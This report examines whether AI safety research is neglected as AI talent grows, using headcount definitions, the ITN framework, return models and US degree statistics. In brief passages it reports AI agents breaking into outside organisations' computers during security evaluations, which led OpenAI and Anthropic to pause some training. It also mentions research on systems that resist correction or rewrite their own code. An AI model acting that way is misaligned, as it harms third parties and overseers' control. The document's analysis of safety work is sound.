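# Measuring whether AI safety work is neglected as AI research talent grows

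## Background: the question and the basic terms

AI safety research is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. It is part of a much larger field that is growing fast, as universities train more AI specialists each year and companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. This growth raises two separate questions: whether the number of people working on safety is growing as fast as the number able to do AI research, and whether it is large enough for the work. Safety research could have too few people even if it keeps pace with the field, or enough even if it falls behind.

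Answering either question requires counting researchers, which means first deciding who is a safety researcher. People in the field disagree about that, and much of the disagreement over whether safety is neglected results from it.

### Safety, preparedness and capabilities

Sandwiching is a way to test techniques for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. A researcher picks a task at which the model is better than a layperson but worse than an expert. The layperson uses a supervision technique to try to get good answers from the model, and the expert marks the results. In one such technique, called debate, the layperson watches a copy of the model attack the model's answer while the model defends it. If the technique works here, it may also work in subjects where no expert exists to mark the answers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding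 and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes sandwiching among many other examples of safety research.

Preparedness work is operational work that readies a developer or a government for dangerous capabilities and incidents, through testing, threat modelling, security, monitoring and incident response. In a typical job, a tester tries to get an unreleased model to explain how to synthesise a dangerous chemical. The tester first writes a threat model (what the imagined attacker wants, can do and knows) and then plays the attacker, which is called red-teaming. This work often leads to a repaired safeguard or a decision about release and may not produce a paper, so a count of papers will miss many of the people who do it.

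Some definitions of safety also exclude the staff who guard a model against thieves and saboteurs. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) cites a description of safety as the prevention of "unintentional harm to life or critical systems". Anyone who counts safety staff by that wording will leave them out, since the harm they prevent is intended.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able or more useful. One example is designing a neural network that learns as much from less data. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks research trends from publication data, gives nearly the same example of work that probably falls outside its definition of safety, although a more accurate system is often more reliable too.

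### A job on the border: teaching a model to follow instructions

A lot of work makes a system both safer and more useful. The best-known example is the project that turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs from the model, and the team used these rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce outputs that the second model scored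 more highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The InstructGPT models were also somewhat safer. On tasks where they should answer only from the supplied text, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked them to be respectful. They did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of bias.

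OpenAI's Alignment team did the work, and the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented it as alignment research, meaning research on making a system act as people intend. In the same announcement, OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers and warned that a model that follows instructions may be easier to misuse when the instructions are harmful.

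Whether the InstructGPT paper counts as safety research depends on the criterion used. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of the safety literature, lists instruction-following with human feedback among the field's influential contributions. However, *Representation Engineering* (2023) includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" in a checklist for judging whether a project advances general capabilities. A count of safety researchers based on the team's name would include all twenty of the InstructGPT paper's authors, while a count based on the checklist may well include none of them.

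*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for side effects of safety work that make AI systems more capable in general. Its examples of such work include modelling users' preferences and making models more truthful. The paper asks safety researchers to report these side effects alongside their safety results. This is workable for a paper but much harder for a person, whose job title doesn't show whether their work has such effects. Even if the side effects were fully reported, people would still disagree about how to value them. Defenders of RLHF argue that researchers had to get this simpler technique working before they could test harder ones such as debate. Critics answer that RLHF made chatbots easier to sell and so sped up the race to build stronger ones.

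Incentives favor labeling work as safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies that present gains in capability as gains in safety to help their reputation, and researchers who frame capabilities work as safety work to please grantmakers. Both practices make safety look better staffed than it is. Applying the same classification rule every year does not fully fix the problem. RLHF went from one team's project to a routine step in building a chatbot, so a count that classifies it as safety will show a boom in safety staff made up largely of people doing ordinary product work.

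### Narrow and broad safety

The other major choice is which harms to include. Narrow safety covers misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), catastrophic misuse (such as someone using AI to build a biological weapon) and loss of human control over AI systems. Broad safety also covers robustness (working properly on noisy, unfamiliar or hostile inputs), fairness, privacy and explainability.

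Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad reading. They define AI safety projects as those that aim to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They show that many people in the field profess a similar definition but in practice treat safety as being about catastrophes caused by future systems. They think this narrower focus is harmful because a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts policymakers hear from.

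That argument is about what the field ought to be. For measurement, it is better to decide which work to count based on the worry behind the question. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI learns little from a total that consists mostly of work on mislabelled data. A list of alignment organisations is similarly unhelpful to someone concerned with discrimination in lending.

The two readings can lead to very different totals. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted 383 safety papers by the risk each addressed, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with what they call undesirable behaviour. That group included papers on systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code, and papers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Their method exaggerates the gap somewhat, because they left out online forums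 and most unreviewed preprints, where much narrow safety research appears. They instead searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align".

The narrow definition is also not always a subset of the broad one. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the rules for a narrow headcount published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The headcount includes people who work on governance and strategy. ETO's definition is intentionally broad, but research on public policy is less likely to meet it, and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning does not.

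| Person | Narrow headcount: *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* | Broad definition for papers: ETO |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher testing ways to supervise stronger models | In | In |
| Policy researcher drafting rules to prevent an AI catastrophe | In | Less likely to be in |
| Researcher removing racial bias from a credit-scoring model | Out | In |
| Researcher on privacy-preserving machine learning | Out | Mostly out |
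| Engineer designing a more data-efficient network | Out | Out |

Some researchers group work on privacy, explainability, robustness and fairness under "trustworthy AI". ETO's *Who cares about trust?* notes that this category overlaps with its own category of AI safety. In 2024, the news outlet Semafor reported that some people in the field criticised the widening of the word "safety" and others praised it.

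### Who employs the researchers, and why no official figure exists

The relevant employers are universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. Universities train researchers and publish most openly. The most important companies here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and control access to them. Nonprofits range from research laboratories to policy institutes. Governments run testing bodies and regulators. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international document on AI safety, has contributors from all four groups: the National University of Singapore, the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the nonprofits FAR.AI and Center for AI Safety, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

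People move between these employers. By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, two of its authors had left OpenAI, one for Anthropic, a competitor, and the other for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Adding up staff lists from different months can therefore count the same person twice.

Official statistics don't separate AI safety researchers from other AI researchers. Statistical offices classify workers by occupation and by their employer's industry, and a researcher who studies how models deceive people has the same occupation as one who makes models faster. Safety publications are also hard to identify. ETO points out that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs. ETO therefore wrote its own definition and trained a classifier to apply it, but its *Still a drop in the bucket* warns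 that the classifier sometimes labels unrelated articles as safety.

Safety work is hardest to measure at companies. Much of their research never becomes public, and Semafor observed that technology companies would say safety is built into their work. That may be partly true, but outsiders cannot check it, and if every engineer works partly on safety, the company has no safety headcount to report.

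### FTE, numerator and denominator

Existing counts often use full-time equivalents, or FTEs. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time people whose hours add up to that. A professor who spends one day of a five-day week on safety is one person in a headcount and 0.2 FTE. The unit suits a field with many part-time workers, but whoever does the counting has to judge which hours qualify. The 80,000 Hours estimate, for instance, leaves out people who are still training for the work. It also leaves out machine learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose.

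Safety's share is the amount of work counted as safety (the numerator) divided by the total with which it is compared (the denominator). Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 200, or 2%, work on safety. Five years later it has 20,000, with 300 on safety. The safety field has grown by half, but its share has fallen to 1.5%. Now suppose someone widened the definition of safety between the two counts, so that the second also includes 150 fairness researchers. The measured share rises to 2.25%, although it fell under the original definition.

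The choice of denominator can be just as misleading. A frontier developer's safety team looks much larger compared with the company's research staff than with its whole workforce, which includes sales and legal departments.

### Where the claim of neglect comes from

The claim took shape well before chatbots became popular. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that helped found the field, argued for early research into aligning future AI systems with human interests. In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors set out research priorities for making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as capable. A year later Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the early technical agenda.

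The term "neglected" comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and working time do the most good. Its members reason that an extra person usually achieves more on a serious problem that few others work on. 80,000 Hours, which came out of this movement, has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and it still makes the case in much the same form. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* compares an estimated few thousand people working on the most important AI risks with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, Nature Conservancy. This compares AI safety with other causes and doesn't show how safety is doing relative to AI research.

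The claim's origins give some reason for caution. 80,000 Hours tries to steer people into this work. ETO belongs to a Georgetown centre that, Semafor reported, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. None of this makes the counts wrong, and both organisations publish their methods. A commenter on *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* raised a more substantial objection, that people who call the work neglected discount the many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of people who say they work on existential risk. If so, a count based on researchers' stated aims will be too low. 80,000 Hours now concedes a similar problem with a 2025 analysis that covered only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety.

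For years, the debate over whether AI safety work is neglected was mostly about where donors should give and graduates should work. Then in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had paused some of its training after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' computers during security evaluations. A company in that position needs people to work out what the agents did, repair the test environments and watch the next training run, and has to find them if they aren't already on its staff.

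## Four meanings of "neglected" and how to test each

If 1,000 of 50,000 AI researchers worked on safety, whether safety was neglected would depend on what "neglected" means. People use the word in at least four ways, and each needs its own test.

| Test | Question | Evidence of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Is safety a small fraction of all AI research, by people, papers or money? | The fraction is below a level that someone can justify |
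| Growth | Is safety work growing more slowly than AI research as a whole? | The fraction falls from year to year |
| Marginal | How much would one more person or dollar achieve in safety? | More than the same person or dollar would achieve elsewhere |
| Adequacy | Can the people in place do the safety tasks that need doing? | Important tasks go undone for lack of people |

The tests can disagree. Suppose 2% of AI researchers work on safety. Safety then looks neglected to anyone who thinks the share should be 5%, but not on the growth test if it has been growing faster than the rest of AI research. One more safety researcher might still achieve very little, for instance if nobody has a promising idea for them to work on. A total of 1,000 safety researchers could be plenty or far too few, depending on the list of tasks.

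The share test is the easiest to apply, but its result is the hardest to interpret because a percentage means little without a benchmark. For example, a hospital might have enough anaesthetists for every operation even if they make up only 2% of its staff.

### Share, growth and the gap

Let S be the number of safety workers and N the number of all AI researchers, including those in safety. Safety's share, S/N, rises whenever S grows by a larger percentage than N. The gap, N − S, is the number of AI researchers who don't work on safety, and it widens whenever N grows by more people than S. Both can happen in the same year, because a large group growing slowly can add more people than a small group growing fast.

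Suppose the number of safety workers (S) starts at 1,000 and grows 30% a year, while the number of AI researchers (N) starts at 50,000 and grows 20%. A year later there are 1,300 safety workers and 60,000 AI researchers. The share has risen from 2% to 2.17%, but the gap has widened by 9,700 people, from 49,000 to 58,700. Depending on the measure, it is true both that safety is catching up and that it is falling further behind.

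The gap is the worse measure of the two because it can't distinguish a neglected field from a well-staffed one. It widens whenever N adds more people than S, which happens as long as S/N is smaller than N's growth rate divided by S's growth rate. In this example the ratio of growth rates is 20/30, so the gap keeps widening until two-thirds of all AI researchers work on safety, which would take about 44 years. To stop it from widening in the first year, safety would have to gain 10,000 people and become eleven times as large.

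The weakness of the growth rate is that it makes small fields look healthy. A field that has grown 100% may only have gone from 10 people to 20. In the invented example, the share grows by a factor of 1.3/1.2, or about 1.083, each year. Reaching 10% means multiplying the share by five, which takes ln 5 / ln 1.083, or about 20 years. By then there would be 1.9 million AI researchers, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how slowly a field can catch up even when it grows 1.5 times as fast as the field it's compared with.

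The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If safety grew 25% a year instead of 30%, it would take about 39 years to reach 10%. A date estimated from two or three headcounts is therefore likely to have a large error.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Neither the share nor the growth rate shows what an extra person would achieve. Effective altruists usually assess that with the ITN framework, which stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for the grantmaker that became Open Philanthropy, according to *ITN framework*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, produced a quantitative version in late 2014.

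80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published in 2016, sets out that version. It uses the words "scale" and "solvability" for importance and tractability. The three factors are:

- Importance: the good done for each percentage point of the problem that people solve.
- Tractability: the percentage of the problem that people solve for each percentage increase in resources.
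- Neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one more person, or one more dollar, represents.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person, because the percentages cancel. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, a full solution would save a million lives, and doubling the workforce would solve 10% of the problem. One more person increases the workforce by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and saves 100 lives. If 10,000 people already worked on it and nothing else were different, one more person would save 10 lives.

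80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, one with 1,000 gets 6, and one with 10,000 gets 4. This score depends only on how many people work on the problem itself, not on how many work in the surrounding field.

The multiplication is true by definition, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, so it predicts nothing about future work unless we assume that importance and tractability stay the same as resources grow. Under that assumption, progress depends on the logarithm of the resources.

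### Why returns might be logarithmic

Let R be the amount of safety work and suppose that its total benefit is k ln R, where k is a constant. Doubling the work then adds k ln 2, whatever the value of R. The value of one more unit of work is the derivative of k ln R, which is k/R. With ten times as much work already done, the next unit is worth a tenth as much. If R grows from 1,000 to 1,300, as in the example above, the value of adding one more person falls by 23%.

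One argument for this curve assumes that researchers are very unsure how hard a problem is. Suppose they think it will take between 100 and 1 million person-years but have no idea where in that range. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating each tenfold step as equally likely to contain the solution. There are four such steps, so each has a 25% chance. Going from 100 to 1,000 person-years therefore adds the same chance of success as going from 100,000 to 1 million, but takes a thousandth of the work. He presents this as a rough approximation for the middle of the range.

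*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses the same idea to work out the value of spending a little more on research now instead of next year. This value is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier (importance), z is the total spent so far (neglectedness) and k reflects how hard the problem is (tractability). Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the ITN framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. The evidence is fairly weak, since any model in which success depends on the logarithm of effort will contain a factor of 1/z.

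He also gave a version for a problem with many funders and applied it to nuclear fusion. He assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year from success, and a 50% chance of succeeding by the time cumulative spending reached 100 times its current total. The value of an extra dollar is 1,000 × 0.5 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22. The inputs are guesses. The calculation does not use the number of physicists in the world.

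Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns are also common in research fields, which contain many problems. If the problems range from very easy to very hard and people solve the easier ones first, each doubling of effort yields roughly the same benefit. In 1978 Nicholas Rescher observed that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially, which is consistent with logarithmic returns. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that it may have other causes.

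Returns may diminish more slowly in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. On a square-root curve, a tenfold increase in people cuts the value of the next person by about two-thirds, compared with nine-tenths on a logarithmic curve. AI safety may be young enough for this to apply, in which case a growing headcount is a weaker reason to work on something else. Cotton-Barratt is unsure, though, whether counting first-rate contributors measures a field's progress well.

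Headcount is also an imperfect measure of R, because R in these models is all the work done to date and headcount covers only the current workforce. The two stay in proportion if the field grows at a steady rate. For example, a field of 1,000 people that has always grown 30% a year has about 4,300 person-years of work behind it. But in a hiring boom, headcount can double in a year while the accumulated work grows much less, so the value of the next person falls by less than it would if R had doubled too.

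### Does more AI research create more need for safety work?

In the expression k/R, R is the absolute amount of safety work, and the number of AI researchers doesn't appear. If 10,000 people take up AI research and the safety problems stay the same, one more safety researcher is worth as much as before. Growth in AI talent matters to the marginal test only if the need for safety work grows with AI research.

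Suppose that M AI systems each need their own safety work, and that S safety workers divide their time equally among them. With logarithmic returns on each system, the total benefit is kM ln(S/M) and the value of one more worker is kM/S. If the number of systems grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, this value is inversely proportional to safety's share of the field, so the share test and the marginal test measure the same thing.

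In the invented field, safety grows 30% in a year and AI research grows 20%. Under this model, the value of one more safety worker falls 8% over that year, compared with 23% if all systems share the same safety work. If AI research grew 40% instead, the value would rise 8%, even though safety had gained 300 people.

The case for a growing need is strongest for preparedness work. Someone who red-teams a model has to do much of the work again for the next one. Cotton-Barratt contrasts one-off problems with known tasks that people perform many times, and testing resembles the latter. Twice as many models will need roughly twice as many testers, unless better tools reduce the work each test takes.

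AI research can also change the safety problems. A supervision technique that works for a chatbot may not work for an agent that runs for days and writes its own software. Cotton-Barratt remarks that more work in a field often increases the number of questions people address. He was writing about effort within a single field, but the point applies fairly well here too, because safety researchers study what other AI research produces.

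Safety work can also be short of time, since more AI researchers may bring dangerous systems sooner. Suppose 1,000 people start on a safety problem from scratch. They can put in 10,000 person-years if the deadline is ten years away and 5,000 if it is five. Under logarithmic returns, an extra person-year is worth twice as much with the shorter deadline. An extra recruit isn't worth twice as much, though, because someone who needs two years of training would have three useful years left instead of eight.

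However, one solution can serve many systems. Cotton-Barratt notes that a question can be enormously hard to answer the first time but trivial to answer again. Other developers could adopt RLHF, for example, without reinventing it. If someone finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, a thousand developers may be able to copy it. The number of researchers needed to find such a method doesn't depend on how many developers later use it.

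Still, a reusable solution may be worth more when more systems depend on it. That makes the problem more important, so an extra safety researcher can become more valuable as AI research grows, even if finding the solution takes the same amount of work as before.

The premise looks sound for testing, monitoring and incident response, but doubtful for research into general methods. A fall in the ratio of testers to models is therefore more worrying than an equally large fall in the ratio of alignment researchers to AI researchers. How much the second fall matters depends heavily on whether alignment results still apply after the next change in how developers build AI.

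### Objections to neglectedness as a guide

Many people object to using neglectedness to decide where to work or give, partly because returns sometimes increase as a field grows. In a field so small that its members have no shared tools and nobody to check their results, new arrivals can make everyone more productive. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Kwa, 2022) gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distributing it to billions of people. Increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

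80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas and that increasing returns are more likely inside a single organisation. It argues that even in a tiny field, the first few people to try a problem find out whether it is easier than everyone thought. This reply is more convincing for AI safety as a whole than for a new five-person specialism within it.

Returns can also be constant. Kwa describes a heap of rubbish in a backyard, where each worker hauls away about as much as the last. In such cases, a newcomer learns nothing useful from the number of people already at work. The relevant measure is how much of the problem each extra dollar solves, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls "leverage".

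A more serious objection is that a field may be small because its problem is too hard. 80,000 Hours accepts this about research on the causes of ageing, which lacks institutes partly because many scientists think progress is very unlikely. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming as saying that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack those problems.

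Kwa answers that problems differ less in tractability than people assume. If doubling the resources for a typical problem has a 10% chance of producing a solution, and returns are logarithmic, then a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have the same chance. He thinks few solvable problems are that hard. The tractability of most problems people seriously consider should therefore fall within a factor of 100, while neglectedness can vary far more. He makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and those for which nobody has a plan.

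People dispute whether AI safety falls under these exceptions. A commenter on Kwa's post cites Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reported that the institute saw no promising way to tackle the core problem of AI risk. If the institute is right, the small number of people working on that problem gives little encouragement. There may also be a limit to what one approach can achieve. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations, judges that no amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk from rogue AI agents to about zero. Preparedness work is easier to defend here, because testers already know how to do much of it.

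80,000 Hours argues that neglectedness is a good sign only when other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. One such reason is that they don't value what the work protects; 80,000 Hours gives the example of future generations' interests. Another is that nobody can make money from solving the problem. A company loses customers when its chatbot invents facts, so it has a reason to pay for a fix. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product, so the company has less reason to pay to prevent it. This makes neglect more plausible for narrow safety than for everyday reliability.

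The framework can also count the size of the field twice. If "tractable" means that one more person would make good progress, it already reflects how many people are working on the problem, and a separate score for neglectedness counts that number again. To avoid this, 80,000 Hours changed how it defines solvability, its term for tractability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* replaced a qualitative score with the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve. The size of the field then enters the calculation only through neglectedness.

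Some critics would drop neglectedness altogether. A short post on EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* says, with deliberate exaggeration, that the concept "has been a disaster for EA" and recommends looking directly at importance and at how much progress is possible at the current margin. *Should you still use the ITN framework?* (2022) also favours direct estimates. It criticises 80,000 Hours for measuring the tractability of AI risk in effort and its neglectedness in dollars, although money did not seem to be the main constraint on the work. A commenter answers that keeping the factors separate limits the damage from one bad guess. That is a fair reason to use the framework for a first look at an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't justify mixing units. If safety has plenty of money but lacks experienced researchers, a dollar figure will misstate how neglected it is.

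*ITN 201* warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when counting the people who work on it. Someone makes this mistake in AI safety if they add up the harm from every possible AI disaster but count only the staff of alignment organisations, because security engineers, regulators and ordinary AI researchers who make systems more reliable also reduce some of that harm.

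80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of its neglectedness scores because it is hard to measure. It expects the tractability score to correct for this, because doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem where others have already tried many of the promising ideas. But the person doing the scoring has to remember to make this correction, and people often quote a low headcount without it.

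### Counting tasks instead of people

The vaccine example also shows that the marginal and adequacy tests can give opposite results. With $1 million in the budget, another million was worth almost nothing, yet the effort was far too small. The same can happen in AI safety when a task has a minimum size. If a proper investigation of an incident takes 20 people, a government with five investigators gains little by adding a sixth, even though it has too few.

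To apply the adequacy test, someone has to list the tasks, decide how well each should be done, and estimate how many workers with the right skills that takes. Suppose companies release 40 advanced models a year and testing each one properly takes 15 person-years. The world then needs 600 testers. If only 300 of the 1,000 safety workers in the invented field can do this job, half the testing goes undone or all of it is half as thorough. Hiring 1,000 more theorists would double the number of safety workers without reducing the shortage of testers.

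The hard part is deciding what work is needed. Almost any team can think of more useful work than it has people for, so unfinished work alone is weak evidence of a shortage. People also disagree about how much testing is enough, and a target such as a fixed share of research spending needs its own justification. The most convincing evidence of a shortage is a task that a developer or government committed to doing, then skipped, cut short or postponed because it couldn't find the staff.

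## Measuring the growth of AI research talent

The share and growth tests compare safety work with AI research as a whole, so they need a count of the people able to do AI research. No official count exists, so people usually use enrolment, degrees, new PhDs, university faculty, published authors or migration instead. These measures currently show different trends. In the United States, fewer students are starting computer science degrees, but the number of new computer science doctorates is at a record high.

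The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), brings most of the series together. The annual index mostly republishes other organisations' data. Some of its summary statements don't match its own charts, so it is worth checking the underlying numbers.

### Enrolment

Enrolment figures are available soonest, because the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center publishes a first estimate from US college records in the same autumn. Stanford HAI reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science at four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026) reports a further 12.4% fall in autumn 2026. The newer figure is based on only 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, which has promised final numbers in January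 (*Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026).

Those two falls would add up to 22%, but Rembert (2026), in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, gives a two-year fall of 18.4% for undergraduates and 27.1% for postgraduates. The undergraduate figures probably differ because Rembert counts computer and information science together, while Stanford HAI's 11% covers only computer science majors.

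Rembert links the fall to a shortage of entry-level coding jobs, so the fall is weak evidence about the supply of researchers. Most computing students never become researchers anyway. The *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the Computing Research Association's annual survey of computing departments in the US and Canada, recorded about 22 bachelor's degrees for every doctorate. A student who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2026 and went on to a PhD would probably finish the PhD in 2035 or later.

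Doctoral enrolment is more informative. The number of new doctoral students fell 12.8% between 2024 and 2025 in departments that answered in both years. A lack of applicants doesn't explain the fall. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that applications to a fixed group of departments rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, although one person can apply to many universities. The association expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of new PhDs in the early 2030s.

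### Degrees and the unused AI code

The National Center for Education Statistics, a US federal agency, counts degrees by subject code. The newest figures in the AI Index are for the academic year 2023–24. A code for artificial intelligence and robotics has existed since at least 2016, but Stanford HAI notes that very few universities use it. Most file their AI students under general computer and information sciences.

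The main reason is probably that the code applies to a whole degree, and most departments teach AI as a specialism within computer science. According to the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs*, only 16 of 135 departments had their own bachelor's degree in AI in 2025, 21 of 136 had a master's and 4 of 136 had a doctorate. At most universities, then, someone who writes a doctoral thesis on neural networks graduates in computer science.

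Universities are adding AI degrees quickly. Another 25 departments were planning a bachelor's degree in AI, and 19 were planning a master's. eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows* counts 193 bachelor's and 310 master's programmes in AI across the US in 2025. The AI master's at the State University of New York at Buffalo grew from five students in 2020 to 103 in 2024. As more universities create these degrees, the number of graduates counted under the AI code will rise even if what students learn stays the same.

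The new degrees also make the fall in computer science harder to interpret. Some of the missing students may have switched to AI or to data science, which had nearly 80,000 students in autumn 2025 (Fernando, 2026, *What Changing College Enrollment Trends Reveal About the Future of Work*). Departments don't consistently include AI degrees in their Taulbee answers, so a student who switches to AI can disappear from the computing totals.

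Instead of relying on the unused code, Stanford HAI counts graduates in "AI-relevant" majors, using a list from a White House report of January 2025. The list has a software group, which includes AI, computer programming and applied mathematics, and a hardware group, which includes electrical engineering and condensed matter physics. The number of master's graduates in the software group rose 82% between 2022 and 2024, to about 95,000. It grew only 17% from 2023 to 2024, which implies growth of about 56% from 2022 to 2023. The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), reported that the number of master's graduates in AI nearly doubled from 2022 to 2023. The choice of majors therefore affects the growth rate as well as the total.

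A master's degree is also weak evidence of research ability. Trine University in Indiana awarded 2,114 master's degrees in the software group in 2024, more than the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Illinois ranked joint third for PhDs in these subjects, while Trine wasn't in the top ten. The master's figure may be a better guide to how many people could do preparedness work, since security engineers and testers don't necessarily need a doctorate.

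The 82% rise no longer reflects current demand. Two-thirds of these master's graduates came from outside the US, and Rembert reports that new foreign enrolment at US universities fell 17% in autumn 2025. In the Taulbee survey, new master's enrolment in computing fell 15% that year and total master's enrolment fell 25%.

### How many new AI PhDs?

A PhD is the qualification that best indicates research ability, because it requires original research. But the number of new AI PhDs each year depends heavily on what counts as an AI PhD.

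| Who is counted | Year | New PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists with a known employment sector, US and Canada (Taulbee survey) | 2024 | 442 |
| All information and communication technology (ICT) graduates, US (OECD) | 2023 | 2,874 |
| "AI software-related" majors, US | 2024 | about 6,030 |
| "AI software-related" and "AI hardware-related" majors, US | 2024 | about 15,580 |

The figure of 6,030 is far too high for a count of AI researchers. It is more than twice the OECD's count of PhDs for the whole of ICT in the US. Many of the people counted must be mathematicians and others whose work may have nothing to do with AI.

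The figure of 442 is too low because it covers only departments that answered the Taulbee survey and leaves out graduates whose first job the department didn't know. The Computing Research Association reports that 157 of the 314 invited departments answered in 2024. In the 2025 survey, departments didn't know the first job of 578 of the 2,093 people who earned computing PhDs in the US, or 28%.

Inside Higher Ed (2024) reported that 28% of new computing PhDs in an earlier Taulbee survey specialised in AI or machine learning. If the same share applied to the OECD's figure of 2,874, the US would produce roughly 800 AI PhDs a year. The number is probably somewhat higher now, because AI has become more popular since that survey.

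The growth rate may be more reliable than the total. The Taulbee count of new AI PhDs rose 22%, from 362 in 2022 to 442 in 2024. The number of departments responding fell from 182 to 157 over the same period, so the real increase was probably larger. To avoid this problem, the Computing Research Association now bases its trends on departments that have responded every year since 2020. Among those departments, new computer science doctorates rose 16% in 2025, to 1,351. That figure covers all of computer science, though AI and machine learning remain the most common specialism.

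The same group took on 15% fewer new doctoral students in 2025. This drop does not yet affect the number of graduates, because most people graduating now started in the early 2020s, when departments were admitting more students.

### Where new AI PhDs go

Stanford HAI's chart differs slightly from its statement that all the growth in AI PhDs between 2022 and 2024 went to academia and that industry's share stayed flat.

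| First job | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 | +8 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 | +66 |
| Government | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Total with a known sector | 362 | 442 | +80 |

Academia accounted for 66 of the 80 extra graduates, or about 83%. The number going into industry stayed almost flat, so industry's share fell from 77% to 65%.

The AI Index also prints an industry share of 62.75% for 2024, which is lower than the 65% obtained by dividing 288 by 442 because its denominator is larger. It implies a total of about 459 graduates, including about 17 who were self-employed, unemployed or in the category "other". The 77% for 2022 excludes them, so 65% is the right figure to compare it with.

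The figure of nine graduates entering government comes from subtracting those who entered industry and academia from the total. Government's share rose from 0.7% (two graduates) in 2021 to 2% (nine graduates). Stanford HAI describes this as a gradual rise, but a few more departments answering the survey could produce a change of that size. Government testing bodies can also hire experienced people from companies, so the number of graduates entering government doesn't measure how many AI experts governments recruit.

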